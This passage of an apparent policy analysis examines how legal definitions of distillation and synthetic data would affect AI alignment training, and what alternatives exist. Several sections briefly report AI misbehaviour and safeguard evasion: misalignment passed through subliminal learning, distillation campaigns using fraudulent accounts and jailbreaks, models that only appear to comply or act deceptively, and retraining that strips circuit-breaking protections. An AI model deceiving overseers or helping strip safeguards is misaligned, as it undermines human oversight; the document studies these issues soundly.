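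These experiments support the earlier point that the danger depends on the particular teacher, because the comparison students also trained on model-generated numbers without harmful effects. The risk came from pairing a faulty teacher with a closely related student. This pairing is common in alignment training, where developers often use a model to write data for itself or its successor. Still, in *Teaching Claude Why*, training Claude Sonnet 4 on advice it had revised greatly reduced its faults. The visible content of that advice affected the test results much more than any hidden signal it carried.

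A developer can reduce the risk by choosing a teacher from an unrelated model family. But the best unrelated teacher may belong to a competitor whose terms of service forbid training on its output, and US lawmakers are trying to penalize violations of such terms.

### New York's short-lived definition

A legal definition of distillation nearly took effect in New York. The version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that passed in June 2025 defined "knowledge distillation" as "any supervised learning technique" that trains a smaller model using a larger one or its output. The smaller model also needed "similar or equivalent capabilities", according to AGORA's copy of the text, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025).

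The definition was meant to stop developers from avoiding the law's safety duties by releasing a smaller copy of a frontier model. It did not prohibit anything. The law covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered a model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's own final training run cost more than $5 million. A model distilled from that distilled model would have fallen outside this rule, because the teacher had to qualify through the computing power used in its own training.

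Passing safety training from a large model to a small one could have met the definition, but the company would only have had to follow the same safety rules for the small model as for the large one. Much of the distillation described above would not have met it. When Anthropic's prompt distillation used the 52-billion-weight model as both teacher and student, there was no smaller model, and the unlearning students were the same size as their teachers. A reward model can be much smaller than its teacher, but a model that only scores answers hardly has "similar or equivalent capabilities". Reinforcement learning on a teacher's scores is also not supervised learning in the usual sense.

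Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amendment that followed, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the whole article and dropped its definition of distillation. When the amendment takes effect in January 2027, a frontier model will be a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

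A threshold on training compute is easier to apply, since a regulator can count operations without deciding whether one model was trained on another's output. But a small model can acquire dangerous abilities from a large one and stay below the threshold. If the small model starts from random weights, it is hard to call it a modification of the large one, so the computing power used to train the large model probably doesn't count towards the small model's total.

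### Federal bills on unauthorised copying

Federal lawmakers are mainly worried about foreign competitors. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web. On 23 April the White House science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, on what it called industrial-scale distillation by foreign entities. The memorandum describes the coordinated use of proxy accounts and jailbreaks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report that recommends penalising "illicit extraction".

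Newsday reports that Anthropic accepts distillation as a legitimate way to train AI systems, and the White House does not object to distillation itself either. Michael Kratsios, who wrote the memorandum, also raised a safety concern. ASIS International quotes him as saying that these campaigns let copiers "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. Copiers may not need to strip anything, because if they ask Claude only for code and mathematics, the student model's training data will contain few refusals to learn from.

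The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), known as the BLADE Act, are bills that define the offence in nearly identical wording. A "model extraction attack" is the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve" another model. The definition applies only if the person also gets around access controls, uses false or unauthorised credentials, or breaks terms of service that specifically forbid such training. Officials may infer the purpose from the pattern of use, such as many coordinated accounts or questions concentrated on one ability.

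Both bills exclude training that the model's owner permits, so neither covers a developer that distils its own model, whatever the method, student size or purpose. The table compares this with New York's 2025 definition and the test clause. In the New York column, "covered" means only that the technique counts as distillation.

| Case | New York, 2025 | Federal bills | Test clause |
|---|---|---|---|
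| A company trains a small model on its large model's refusals | Covered, if their capabilities are similar | Not covered | Covered |
| A company makes a prompted behaviour permanent in the same model, using probabilities | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, if "data" includes probabilities |
| A company distils an unlearned model into a new one of the same size, using probabilities | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, if "data" includes probabilities |
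| A British university trains a safety filter on a closed US model's answers, against its terms | Probably not covered | Covered | Covered |
| A Chinese company copies a US model through fake accounts | Covered, if the copy is smaller and has similar capabilities | Covered | Covered |

Both bills would let officials pursue the university, though they probably would not do so over a safety filter. Neither bill exempts safety research, and both cover any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack, not only those in China and Russia. Under the BLADE Act, the Commerce Department would have to add organisations it identified as attackers to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them, and the president would have to freeze their US assets. The president could waive either penalty.

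The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, considers the House bill a good starting point but argues that its definition of an attack is too broad because it relies heavily on terms of service. A company writes its own terms, so it could change what counts as an attack by changing them. It could permit outside safety research, or forbid research that might embarrass it. LawAI also questions the common assumption that distillation is theft.

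Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced its bill in April, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, and the U.S. Senate referred the BLADE Act to its banking committee in August. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of October, the government had not put any Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List over distillation.

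A third bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would leave the definition of a distillation attack to specialists at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, who would write voluntary guidance on preventing such attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, they would first have to distinguish these attacks from the ordinary sharing among developers of open models. Because the guidance would be voluntary, a poor definition would do less harm than in a law with sanctions.

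## Existing definitions of synthetic data, tested on borderline cases

A ban on synthetic training data would need a definition of "synthetic", and several exist. Scholars and lawmakers wrote most of them to protect privacy or to make companies disclose what they train on, so they had little reason to draw a precise boundary. A vague definition is good enough for a hospital that wants to share realistic but invented patient records, but a developer who faces penalties for training on the wrong data needs to know which data the ban covers.

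### Scholarly definitions

A 2022 report for the Royal Society by James Jordon and colleagues defines synthetic data as data "generated using a purpose-built mathematical model or algorithm" to solve a data science task. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes, 2026) adopts this definition and describes training a machine learning model as a typical task.

The definition usefully covers only data generated for a data science task. If a chatbot answers a customer's question and the answer later turns up in a web crawl, the answer isn't synthetic data, because nobody generated it for such a task. The term "purpose-built" is harder to apply. It suits a program built to produce imitation patient records, but Claude has many other uses. Read literally, the definition covers a reward model's scores, because developers build reward models to produce them, but it might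 not cover an essay by Claude. It is probably better to treat the developer's whole set-up, including Claude, the prompts and the filters, as the purpose-built algorithm.

Cofone and colleagues were replying to a 2024 article by Michal Gal and Orla Lynskey, who count any artificial data with "analytical value" as synthetic and note that it usually comes from an algorithm or a simulation. Nobody would train a model on data without analytical value, so whether training data is synthetic depends almost entirely on what counts as "artificial". Gal and Lynskey apply the word even to routine corrections, such as converting a few entries from hours to minutes to match the rest of a table. Cofone and colleagues exclude such corrections because they make collected data more accurate rather than replacing it with something invented. By the same reasoning, a spell-checked essay would be synthetic for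 Gal and Lynskey but not for Cofone and colleagues.

Cofone and colleagues then sort synthetic data by how far it depends on assumptions about the "ground truth", the real-world facts the data should represent. Their running example is a program Amazon designed to rank job applicants. It learned from past résumés, mostly from men, and marked applicants down for signs that they were women.

Transformed data is collected data that someone has altered while keeping some of its statistical properties, usually to hide details. Amazon could have disguised its old résumés this way before asking outsiders to find the bias. Augmented data extends a collected dataset to make it represent reality more accurately. Amazon might have done this by generating more résumés from women. Simulated data comes almost entirely from background knowledge. If Amazon had a good theory of what successful female employees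 have in common, it could have used that theory to invent résumés.

Simulated data can be excellent when the background knowledge is as exact as the rules of Go. But with only three measured points, the true shape might be a line, a parabola or a triangle. A thousand synthetic points generated from the wrong shape would make the mistake look well supported.

For this reason, Cofone and colleagues think the line between real and synthetic data matters less than many legal discussions assume. They want regulators to look at the risks that a particular use poses to privacy, accuracy and fairness, and they conclude that synthetic data should not be "uniformly disfavored or given a pass". But they disagree with Gal and Lynskey, who favour rules on how people use data over rules on its provenance, because they think regulators also need to know how the data was produced and on what assumptions.

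Data for alignment training does not fit this scheme well. A revised answer in Constitutional AI shows how a model should behave, not how anyone does behave, so no survey or measurement could reveal whether it is accurate. The nearest category is simulated data, with the constitution in place of the rules of Go. A regulator could check whether the answers follow the constitution, but would have to judge the constitution itself on its merits.

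In the experiments on subliminal learning, the lists of numbers that made student models misaligned contained no claims about the world, so checking their ground-truth assumptions would have revealed nothing. A useful provenance record would also have to name the model that generated the data.

Researchers who start from the same definition don't always mean the same thing by it. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues, 2026) adopts the Royal Society's wording but restricts it to data generated from real-world data, which excludes simulation. The restriction makes sense in a study of privacy, since a patient invented from textbook knowledge has no real counterpart to expose. A ban with the same restriction would exempt the games AlphaZero played against itself, because they weren't generated from real-world data.

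### California's "seed data"

California's AB 2013, enacted in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data. According to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), the law defines synthetic data generation as a process that uses "seed data" to create artificial data with "some of the statistical characteristics" of the original.

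Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with an average age of 52, a third of whom have diabetes. It uses them to generate 1,000 imaginary patients with the same average age and rate of diabetes. A researcher who studied the imaginary patients would reach roughly the same conclusions on both measures. The real records are the seed data, and the example meets every part of the definition. The definition doesn't require a computer, so if a nurse read the records and made up similar patients by hand, those patients would arguably be synthetic data too.

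Lawmakers were also thinking about chatbots. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 2013* (2024), quotes a newspaper report that OpenAI's Sam Altman expected companies to train AI on AI-generated text. The analysis warns that synthetic data can introduce bias, produce models that do well in tests but badly in real use, and cause model collapse. The bill's author wanted consumers to know about such data so they could compare AI products and decide how much to trust them.

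For that purpose, a loose definition does little harm. A developer must state whether it used synthetic data generation and may explain why, but it need not give an amount. A company with one synthetic document in a million gives the same answer as one whose data is half synthetic. An amendment in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025) kept this requirement. The law mentions no penalties, according to Perkins Coie's *AB 2013 New California AI Law Mandates Disclosure GenAI Training Data*.

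The disclosures that Goodwin reviewed are correspondingly thin. A consumer learns from them that OpenAI and Anthropic both use synthetic data, which was already widely known, and gets no help in choosing between them.

AB 2013 also defines "train" to include testing and validating a system. In a disclosure law, this only means that companies must document their test data as well. If a drafter copied this definition into the test clause, developers could no longer test a model with attacks that another model wrote, which is the part of automated red-teaming that the clause currently allows.

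### Utah's two definitions

Utah has one definition of synthetic data for businesses and another for government. The Utah Code's *13-61-101 Definitions*, part of the consumer privacy law, describes it as data "generated by computer algorithms or statistical models" that "does not contain personal data". It also classes synthetic data as deidentified data, which it excludes from the definition of personal data. A company that replaces its customer records with synthetic ones can therefore avoid privacy duties for the new records. The law firm Akin Gump welcomed this as clear guidance, in *Utah Updates Consumer Privacy and Protection Acts with AI-Focused Provisions*.

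The guidance is less clear when synthetic data resembles a real person too closely. Suppose an algorithm invents a patient whose age, town and rare disease match only one resident of Utah. The record is synthetic if it contains no personal data. Information that points to an identifiable person is normally personal data unless it is deidentified, and synthetic data counts as deidentified. The definitions are circular, so a lawyer could argue either that the record is synthetic or that it is personal data. A new version of the section takes effect on 1 January 2027.

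European law avoids the circular definition by looking at the risk of identification. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues explain that synthetic data can still be personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation. It counts as personal data if someone could identify a person by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology.

For data held by government bodies, the Utah Code defines synthetic data as artificial data that is "generated from personal data" and models its statistical properties. A set of invented patient records based on real ones can satisfy both this definition and Utah's definition for businesses. A machine-made arithmetic problem satisfies only the business definition, because no personal data went into it.

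Either definition would have strange effects in a ban on training. Under the consumer definition, a developer could make a model-written conversation legal by adding a real person's phone number, because the conversation would then contain personal data and no longer count as synthetic. Under the government definition, the ban would cover imitation medical records but almost none of the data that developers use for alignment. Utah's laws regulate privacy, and the definitions work tolerably well for that purpose.

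The California and Utah texts also disprove the conclusion in *The Synthetic Mirror* (Momha, 2025) that the EU's AI Act was the only AI or privacy law to mention synthetic data explicitly. Momha searched for phrases such as "synthetic data" and "data generated by computer algorithms", and reported that no US state or federal law mentioned synthetic data explicitly. But California had enacted AB 2013 the year before, and Utah's consumer definition matches two of the search phrases almost word for word. Momha acknowledges that the search was preliminary. The paper discusses results for the EU, the US, the UK and Singapore, so it is no guide to Chinese law.

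### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act mentions synthetic data more than once but never defines it. The best-known mention was in Article 10, which sets conditions for using sensitive personal data, such as health or ethnicity, to find and correct bias in high-risk AI systems. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments from July 2026, repeats the conditions in a new Article 4a and also applies them to other AI systems and models. A company may use the sensitive data only if it can't find and correct bias effectively with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data".

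The test clause would work against this rule. Suppose a program that assesses applications for public permits treats an ethnic minority unfairly. Article 4a encourages the developer to correct the bias with invented applicants before using records of real people's ethnicity. Under the test clause, the developer could use AI-generated applicants to measure the bias but not to retrain the program. If anonymised records and ordinary software couldn't supply a substitute, the developer would have a good argument that it met the condition for using real records. The ban would then increase the use of the most sensitive kind of personal data, even though people supported it partly to protect personal data.

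The Omnibus also prohibits AI systems that foreseeably generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the official explanation, which lists "refusal training" among the possible safeguards. Under the test clause, developers could still comply by training models on refusals that people wrote, but they would lose the cheaper way to do training that European law now encourages.

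The Act also counts the computation used to generate synthetic data before a model's release as part of the model's training computation (European Commission, *Recital 111*). If the total exceeds 10²⁵ operations, the Act treats a general-purpose model as a possible source of systemic risk and places extra duties on its developer. The European Commission (2025) repeats this threshold in its guidelines.

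Generating synthetic data can take little computation compared with the threshold. The K2 Team's two open models generated 1.2 trillion tokens of maths solutions. If Qwen3-32B, which has about 32 billion weights, had generated them all, it would have used about 8 × 10²² operations, assuming roughly two operations per weight for each token. That is less than 1% of the threshold. An unclear definition matters much less in this calculation than in a ban. If a developer wrongly leaves out a batch of data, its total is slightly too low, but the same mistake under the test clause would turn lawful training into an offence.

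The provision closest to the test clause is in the form that developers must use to summarise their training data. The European Commission's *EU Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* presents the form as a way to increase transparency. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, developers must report whether they used synthetic data from other AI models and, if so, name those models and describe how they were trained.

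The European form has produced better information than California's law. OpenAI's European summary for GPT-6 Astra names three of the models that generated its data, and an outsider would need to know the teacher model to trace an inherited fault. As Mondaq summarises it, though, the form covers only "other" models, so it seems to exclude a model's own attempts in reinforcement learning, which the test clause includes.

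### Ten borderline cases

The table applies four of the definitions to items a developer might train a language model on. Unless a row indicates otherwise, the developer produced the item for training.

| Case | Royal Society | California | Utah, consumer law | Test clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student's essay from the web, after a spell-check | Not covered: the student had no data science task | Probably not: the essay is hardly "artificial" | Probably not: software corrected it but did not generate it | Covered, if the spell-checker is an AI model |
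| A machine translation of a web page | Covered | Probably covered: the original page is the seed | Covered, if it contains no personal data | Covered, if the translator is an AI model |
| A model's transcript of a recorded talk | Arguable: a model produced the text, but from real speech | Probably not: the transcript records real words | Arguable, and not covered if it contains personal data | Covered, read literally |
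| A model's draft that a person edited | Covered, if "purpose-built" can include a chatbot | Depends on what the model's seed was | Probably covered, if it contains no personal data | Covered |
| A person's draft that a model edited | Covered, if "purpose-built" can include a chatbot | Covered: the person's draft is the seed | Probably covered, if it contains no personal data | Covered |
| Human text that a model selected | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, on the natural reading |
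| A reward model's score | Covered | Probably not: a score resembles no seed | Covered | Covered, if "data" includes scores |
| Games that a program played against itself | Covered | Not covered: the program needs only the rules | Covered | Covered |
| Results of a physics simulation | Covered | Not covered, unless it started from measurements | Covered | Not covered, unless an AI model is part of the simulator |
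| Maths problems from a fixed template | Covered | Probably not: a template is not data | Covered | Not covered |

Gal and Lynskey's definition would cover most of these cases but would clearly exclude human text that a model selected. The four definitions in the table clearly agree only on that case. This is a little surprising, because selection on the K2 Team's scale affects a model far more than a spell-checker could.

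For a law against AI that improves itself, the test clause handles the last three rows best, because it covers the program that learns from its own games but not ordinary simulations or templates. California's definition would not cover that program's games, and the Royal Society's and Utah's would cover physics simulations. The test clause does worst at the top of the table, where it could make a student's essay illegal as training data because a model had corrected one word.

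Transcription is a borderline case that arises in practice. The California committee's analysis cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Google had transcribed YouTube videos to get text for training. A model generates every word of such a transcript, but the speaker had already chosen those words. If the model gets 5% of them wrong, the transcript of a 1,000-word talk contains 50 words that come from the model alone. Because "in part" sets no minimum, those 50 words could make the whole transcript synthetic, which would be an odd result.

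A drafter could define synthetic data by who chose the words, which would make transcripts human and translations synthetic, or by who supplied the meaning, which would make both human. The second test would also classify a web page rephrased by a model as human. Arcee's Trinity models drew on about 6.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text, mostly rephrased web pages, so a ban using that test would exempt most of the synthetic text in that project.

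The two editing cases in the table can involve very different contributions from the model, even though they look similar. Suppose a model writes 1,000 words and a person replaces 600 of them, and in another case a person writes 1,000 words and a model replaces 400. Both finished texts contain 400 words from a model, but the model probably chose the argument in the first and tidied the prose in the second. A word count would miss this difference, and an inspector would need the earlier drafts to do the count.

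If any human edit made a model's draft legal, developers could easily get around the ban. Changing one word in each of 200,000 conversations, at one minute per conversation, would take about 3,300 hours, which is less than two years of full-time work for one person. If no amount of human editing were enough, a document would be forbidden even if its author had rewritten nearly all of a chatbot's first draft. A sensible rule would require substantial human work, but somebody would have to decide what counted as substantial for each document.

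### Constitutional AI under California's wording

Constitutional AI easily fits the test clause, since one model writes the revised answers and another trains on them. California's wording is harder to apply because it requires seed data, and the revised answers are meant to differ from the original answers.

The draft is the obvious seed. In the wifi example, the draft tried to help with the hacking and the revision advised against it. The team wanted to change the most important characteristic, the harmfulness of the answer, but California requires only "some" shared characteristics. The revised answers are in the same language as the drafts, deal with the same subjects and still reply to a user. Many such features would survive across the roughly 731,000 revisions in the original experiment, so on this reading the revisions are synthetic data.

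Nearly any two collections of English text share some characteristics, such as how often the word "the" appears. If that is enough to meet the condition, it excludes almost nothing that anyone makes from a source. If the shared characteristics have to be important ones, the revisions might not meet it, because they were meant to change the most important one. AB 2013 gives no way to choose between these readings. A disclosure law can work without one, because a developer in doubt can report that it used synthetic data.

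The seed data could also be the text on which the model originally trained. AB 2013 describes generative AI as producing "derived synthetic content" that "emulates the structure and characteristics of the artificial intelligence's training data". If training data counts as seed data, everything a language model writes is synthetic, including revisions, attacks for red-teaming and answers in reinforcement learning. That reading would match what the committee's analysis discussed. But it is weakened by lawmakers' use of two terms, "training data" and "seed data", because courts often presume that different words in the same law mean different things.

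Even the broadest reading of "seed data" might not cover the second stage of Constitutional AI, where the data include the feedback model's labels, such as 80% for one answer and 20% for the other. AB 2013 treats labels as part of a dataset, since developers must describe the types of labels they use. But a pair of probabilities shares few statistical characteristics with the answers it compares. It might resemble a set of human preferences if the feedback model had learned from one. A ban that used California's wording could therefore forbid the model-written revisions and allow the AI preferences, although both serve the same purpose.

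### Narrower wording

A drafter could remove many of the borderline cases by combining the better parts of these definitions. The Royal Society's wording depends on why someone generated the data, and the test clause depends on whether an AI model generated it. A ban using both criteria could prohibit training with "text that a developer has an AI model write in order to train a model".

This wording would exempt the student's essay, because the developer neither wrote it nor asked for the spell-check. It would also exempt chatbot text that a web crawler happened to collect, so ordinary pretraining on the current web would be legal again. Reward scores, physics simulations and templates would be exempt too. Transcripts would probably be exempt if "write" meant choosing the words, though translations a developer ordered would not. A developer might still pay an outside company to generate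 text and then claim to have found it, so the law would need a rule against that.

A minimum share of model-written words would exempt more of the minor cases. If the minimum were half, light editing by a model would be legal, but developers would have to keep drafts. Neither change would exempt the methods described in earlier sections. In Constitutional AI, a model writes every word of a revised answer, and the developer requests it specifically for training. The same is true of GPT-Red's attacks, the conversations that train Anthropic's filters and the answers a model generates during RLHF.

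Most alignment data is therefore clearly synthetic under any definition that fits the ordinary meaning of the term. The borderline cases are the ones a ban would cover by accident, and better drafting can exclude them. The definition would need far less narrowing to permit pretraining on the open web than to permit Constitutional AI.

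## What alignment training could use instead, and whether a safety exemption would work

Better drafting can't keep a ban from covering most alignment data, so developers would have to replace that data or lawmakers would have to exempt it. The test clause allows several substitutes. People can write and rank examples, developers can remove dangerous material before training, and some methods change a finished model's behavior without training it.

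### Human demonstrations and rankings

In 2022 OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three sets of prompts used in training. People wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. For the second set, of 33,000 prompts, people ranked four to nine answers to each, which gave at least about 200,000 comparisons for training a reward model. OpenAI used the third set, of 31,000 prompts with no human labels, for reinforcement learning.

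The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers over GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

InstructGPT is a standard example of learning from human feedback, but models wrote the answers that the contractors ranked. The test clause would allow only the first step, fine-tuning on human-written answers. The contractors preferred the model from that step to GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, but liked it less than the finished InstructGPT. In a toxicity test, this fine-tuned model was the least toxic that OpenAI tried, but people also liked its output least, possibly because it was very short or garbled. A developer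 could still build an assistant from human data alone, but without the later training on ranked answers that led contractors to prefer the finished InstructGPT.

Developers could recover part of the ranking stage by paying people to write both answers in each pair. They could then train a model on the pairs using direct preference optimisation, which does not require the model to write anything. But the model would never learn from its own mistakes, because people asked to write bad answers will make the mistakes that occur to them, and a model's typical mistakes may be quite different.

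Price would hardly stop a large company from buying human labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that a human comparison cost $0.67, based on Google Cloud's 2023 rate of $0.11 per 50 words, and that an AI comparison cost $0.06. They left out the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the AI labeller. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports a much bigger gap. Three people judging a single pair cost ¥6.3, while GPT-3.5 judged all 36 pairs among nine answers for ¥0.32. But GPT-3.5 was much less accurate on problem-solving than on open questions, so some of the saving came with lower-quality labels.

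Human labels cost more today. CostBench's *All Surge AI Plans & Pricing* lists $1.50 per comparison at Surge AI, which sells training data. Job adverts offer another way to estimate the cost. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* gives a median of $50 an hour in December 2026, and the same site's *The AI Training Rate Card* gives $90 for red-teaming work open to US residents. Lawyers can earn $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The table shows the cost of 300,000 comparisons, slightly fewer than Constitutional AI used. The last three rows assume that each comparison takes five minutes.

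| Basis for the estimate | Cost per comparison | Cost of 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI label, 2023 | $0.06 | $18,000 |
| Human label, 2023 | $0.67 | $201,000 |
| Surge AI's list price, 2026 | $1.50 | $450,000 |
| Typical AI trainer at $50 an hour | $4.17 | $1.25 million |
| Red-teamer at $90 an hour | $7.50 | $2.25 million |
| Lawyer at $400 an hour | $33.33 | $10 million |

The hourly figures exclude any fees the recruiting companies add. Even so, $10 million is only about 1% of the roughly $1 billion a year that each leading developer spends on human data. Lu (2025) cites the $1 billion figure from *Time* in *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) also cites an estimate that the preference data for Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, cost around $8 million.

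Writing the answers would cost more than judging them. Under the test clause, 300,000 separate comparisons would need 600,000 human-written answers. At $3 each, the price Surge AI lists for written examples, the answers would cost $1.8 million, but $3 pays for less than four minutes of work at $50 an hour. If each answer took half an hour at that rate, the total would be $15 million, which OpenAI could easily afford but most universities could not. Someone who earns a few dollars per answer also has an obvious reason to let a chatbot write it, and the developer would then break the law without knowing.

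A ban would also rule out mixing human and AI labels. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes research on combining many biased AI labels with a few good human ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes sending the hard cases to people and the rest to a model, and gives the rule of thumb that human data is "high-noise and low-bias". A small set of human labels can therefore help correct the bias shared across a large set of AI labels. Mixing doesn't always help, though. When Lee and colleagues trained a model on both kinds of label, judges preferred it to a model trained on human labels alone only 48% of the time.

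Human labels can share a bias too. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT began by saying that nobody could accurately predict this. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged so much partly because they told the contractors to reward humility.

### What people can't check

Paying people more improves their judgments only if they can tell a good answer from a bad one. Someone with five minutes to compare two 3,000-line programs can't read them properly and may choose the one with clearer comments. Training then rewards clear comments whether or not the program works. Developers use AI-assisted feedback partly because a model can read both programs in full and point the person to a suspicious line.

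*The Compliance Gap* (2026) tested whether people could tell if an AI had really followed its instructions or only appeared to. Ten volunteers read records of AI sessions and, by majority vote, recognised none of the 15 in which the AI had complied. The study was small and deliberately difficult. The volunteers also judged from text alone, so a log of the AI's actions might have helped more than extra volunteers.

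People did better in a much larger test, reported in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). In that test, 416 people made 35,613 judgments on 3,957 items, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. Panels of three, deciding by vote, were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet model. On 12.7% of all items the panel was right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%.

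The team then showed people three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons. On the items Sonnet had got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they did better on the items Sonnet had got right. The comparison can't prove that the suggestions caused the drop, but *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found similar behaviour on 122 difficult items, where people adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

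These results partly support human-only supervision. Unaided people were nearly as accurate as Sonnet and made different mistakes. They also recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions. But Shi and colleagues chose tasks that had reliable answers and on which models scored below 70%. People may do much worse on work that is too long to read or that no available expert understands, and developers will need feedback on more such work as models improve.

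A ban would also make better forms of AI assistance harder to use. If a person labels an answer after reading a model's advice, the model has arguably generated the label "in part". Shi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on AI more sensibly when it gave them evidence without a verdict. A developer could study this kind of help under the test clause, but training on the resulting labels would be legally risky.

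### Removing dangerous material

Developers can also prevent some harm by removing text from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using biology facts as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. They removed up to about 9% of the documents, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models performed normally on other subjects but poorly on the target material. They also resisted relearning it through 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand.

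The simpler of the team's two filters would be legal under the test clause. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, listed suspicious terms, and ordinary software removed every document that contained at least two of them. No model trained on the list. The more precise filter instead passed those documents to a classifier, which kept many harmless ones. In the last stage of training, this cut the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. But a language model labeled some of the classifier's training examples, so training it would breach the clause if "data" includes labels. People could label those examples instead.

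The team also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers to contain errors, then trained models on the results. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the questions it was meant to make harder, so a ban on this use of synthetic data would have done no harm.

Even a perfect filter would have limits. A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous facts if they appear in its prompt, as they might when an AI agent searches the web. Filtering also appears to work much less well on behaviour than on knowledge. Two other teams removed toxic and other harmful text, and their models sometimes became easier to attack, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge because a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no particular fact to be abusive or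 to go along with a harmful request. Filtering could therefore replace some of the unlearning described earlier, but it can't replace Constitutional AI, which teaches a model how to respond.

Even for knowledge and skills, the benefit varies by subject. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81%, and the previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%. Removing the material therefore reduced the improvement over K3 by only about a sixth.

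Hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The cuts may also have come too late, because the model probably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as built on the same base as K3 and different mainly in its later training.

### Adjusting a model's internal activity

A language model computes a long series of numbers between reading a word and predicting the next one. In a method called steering, developers change some of these numbers while the model is running. To make a model more honest, for example, they can record its internal activity on honest and dishonest answers and compare the averages:

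> direction = average activity on honest answers − average activity on dishonest answers
>
> adjusted activity = original activity + c × direction

The number c sets the strength of the adjustment. Setting it too low has no effect, while setting it too high makes the model's writing incoherent. Steering is legal under the test clause even if a model wrote all the example answers, because it doesn't change the weights and so isn't training. But the developer has to know which behaviour to adjust, and the adjustment can have unwanted effects. In the AuditBench experiments described earlier, changing a model's activity to make it more honest made its planted faults harder to find.

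Circuit-breaking trains small additions to a model, using the model's internal activity as the training target. Training keeps that activity close to the original on harmless text and pushes it in an unrelated direction on dangerous text, so that the model can't process the dangerous text properly. O'Brien and colleagues found that this stopped a model from using dangerous passages in its prompt, which filtering had failed to do.

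However, a little more training on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit-breaking. That is a serious weakness in an open model, because anyone who adapts the model for ordinary work could remove the protection by accident. Combining circuit-breaking with filtering gave the best results overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and put the facts in its prompt. It is also unclear whether a ban would cover circuit-breaking. Even if people wrote all the text, the model's own recorded activity sets the training target, which raises the same legal question as using a teacher's probabilities in distillation.

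Developers can also place written instructions before every conversation. This is cheap and clearly legal, but it worked less well than training in the InstructGPT experiments, where contractors preferred the trained model to a prompted GPT-3 71% of the time. Current models follow instructions far better than GPT-3 did, largely because of training that the clause would prohibit.

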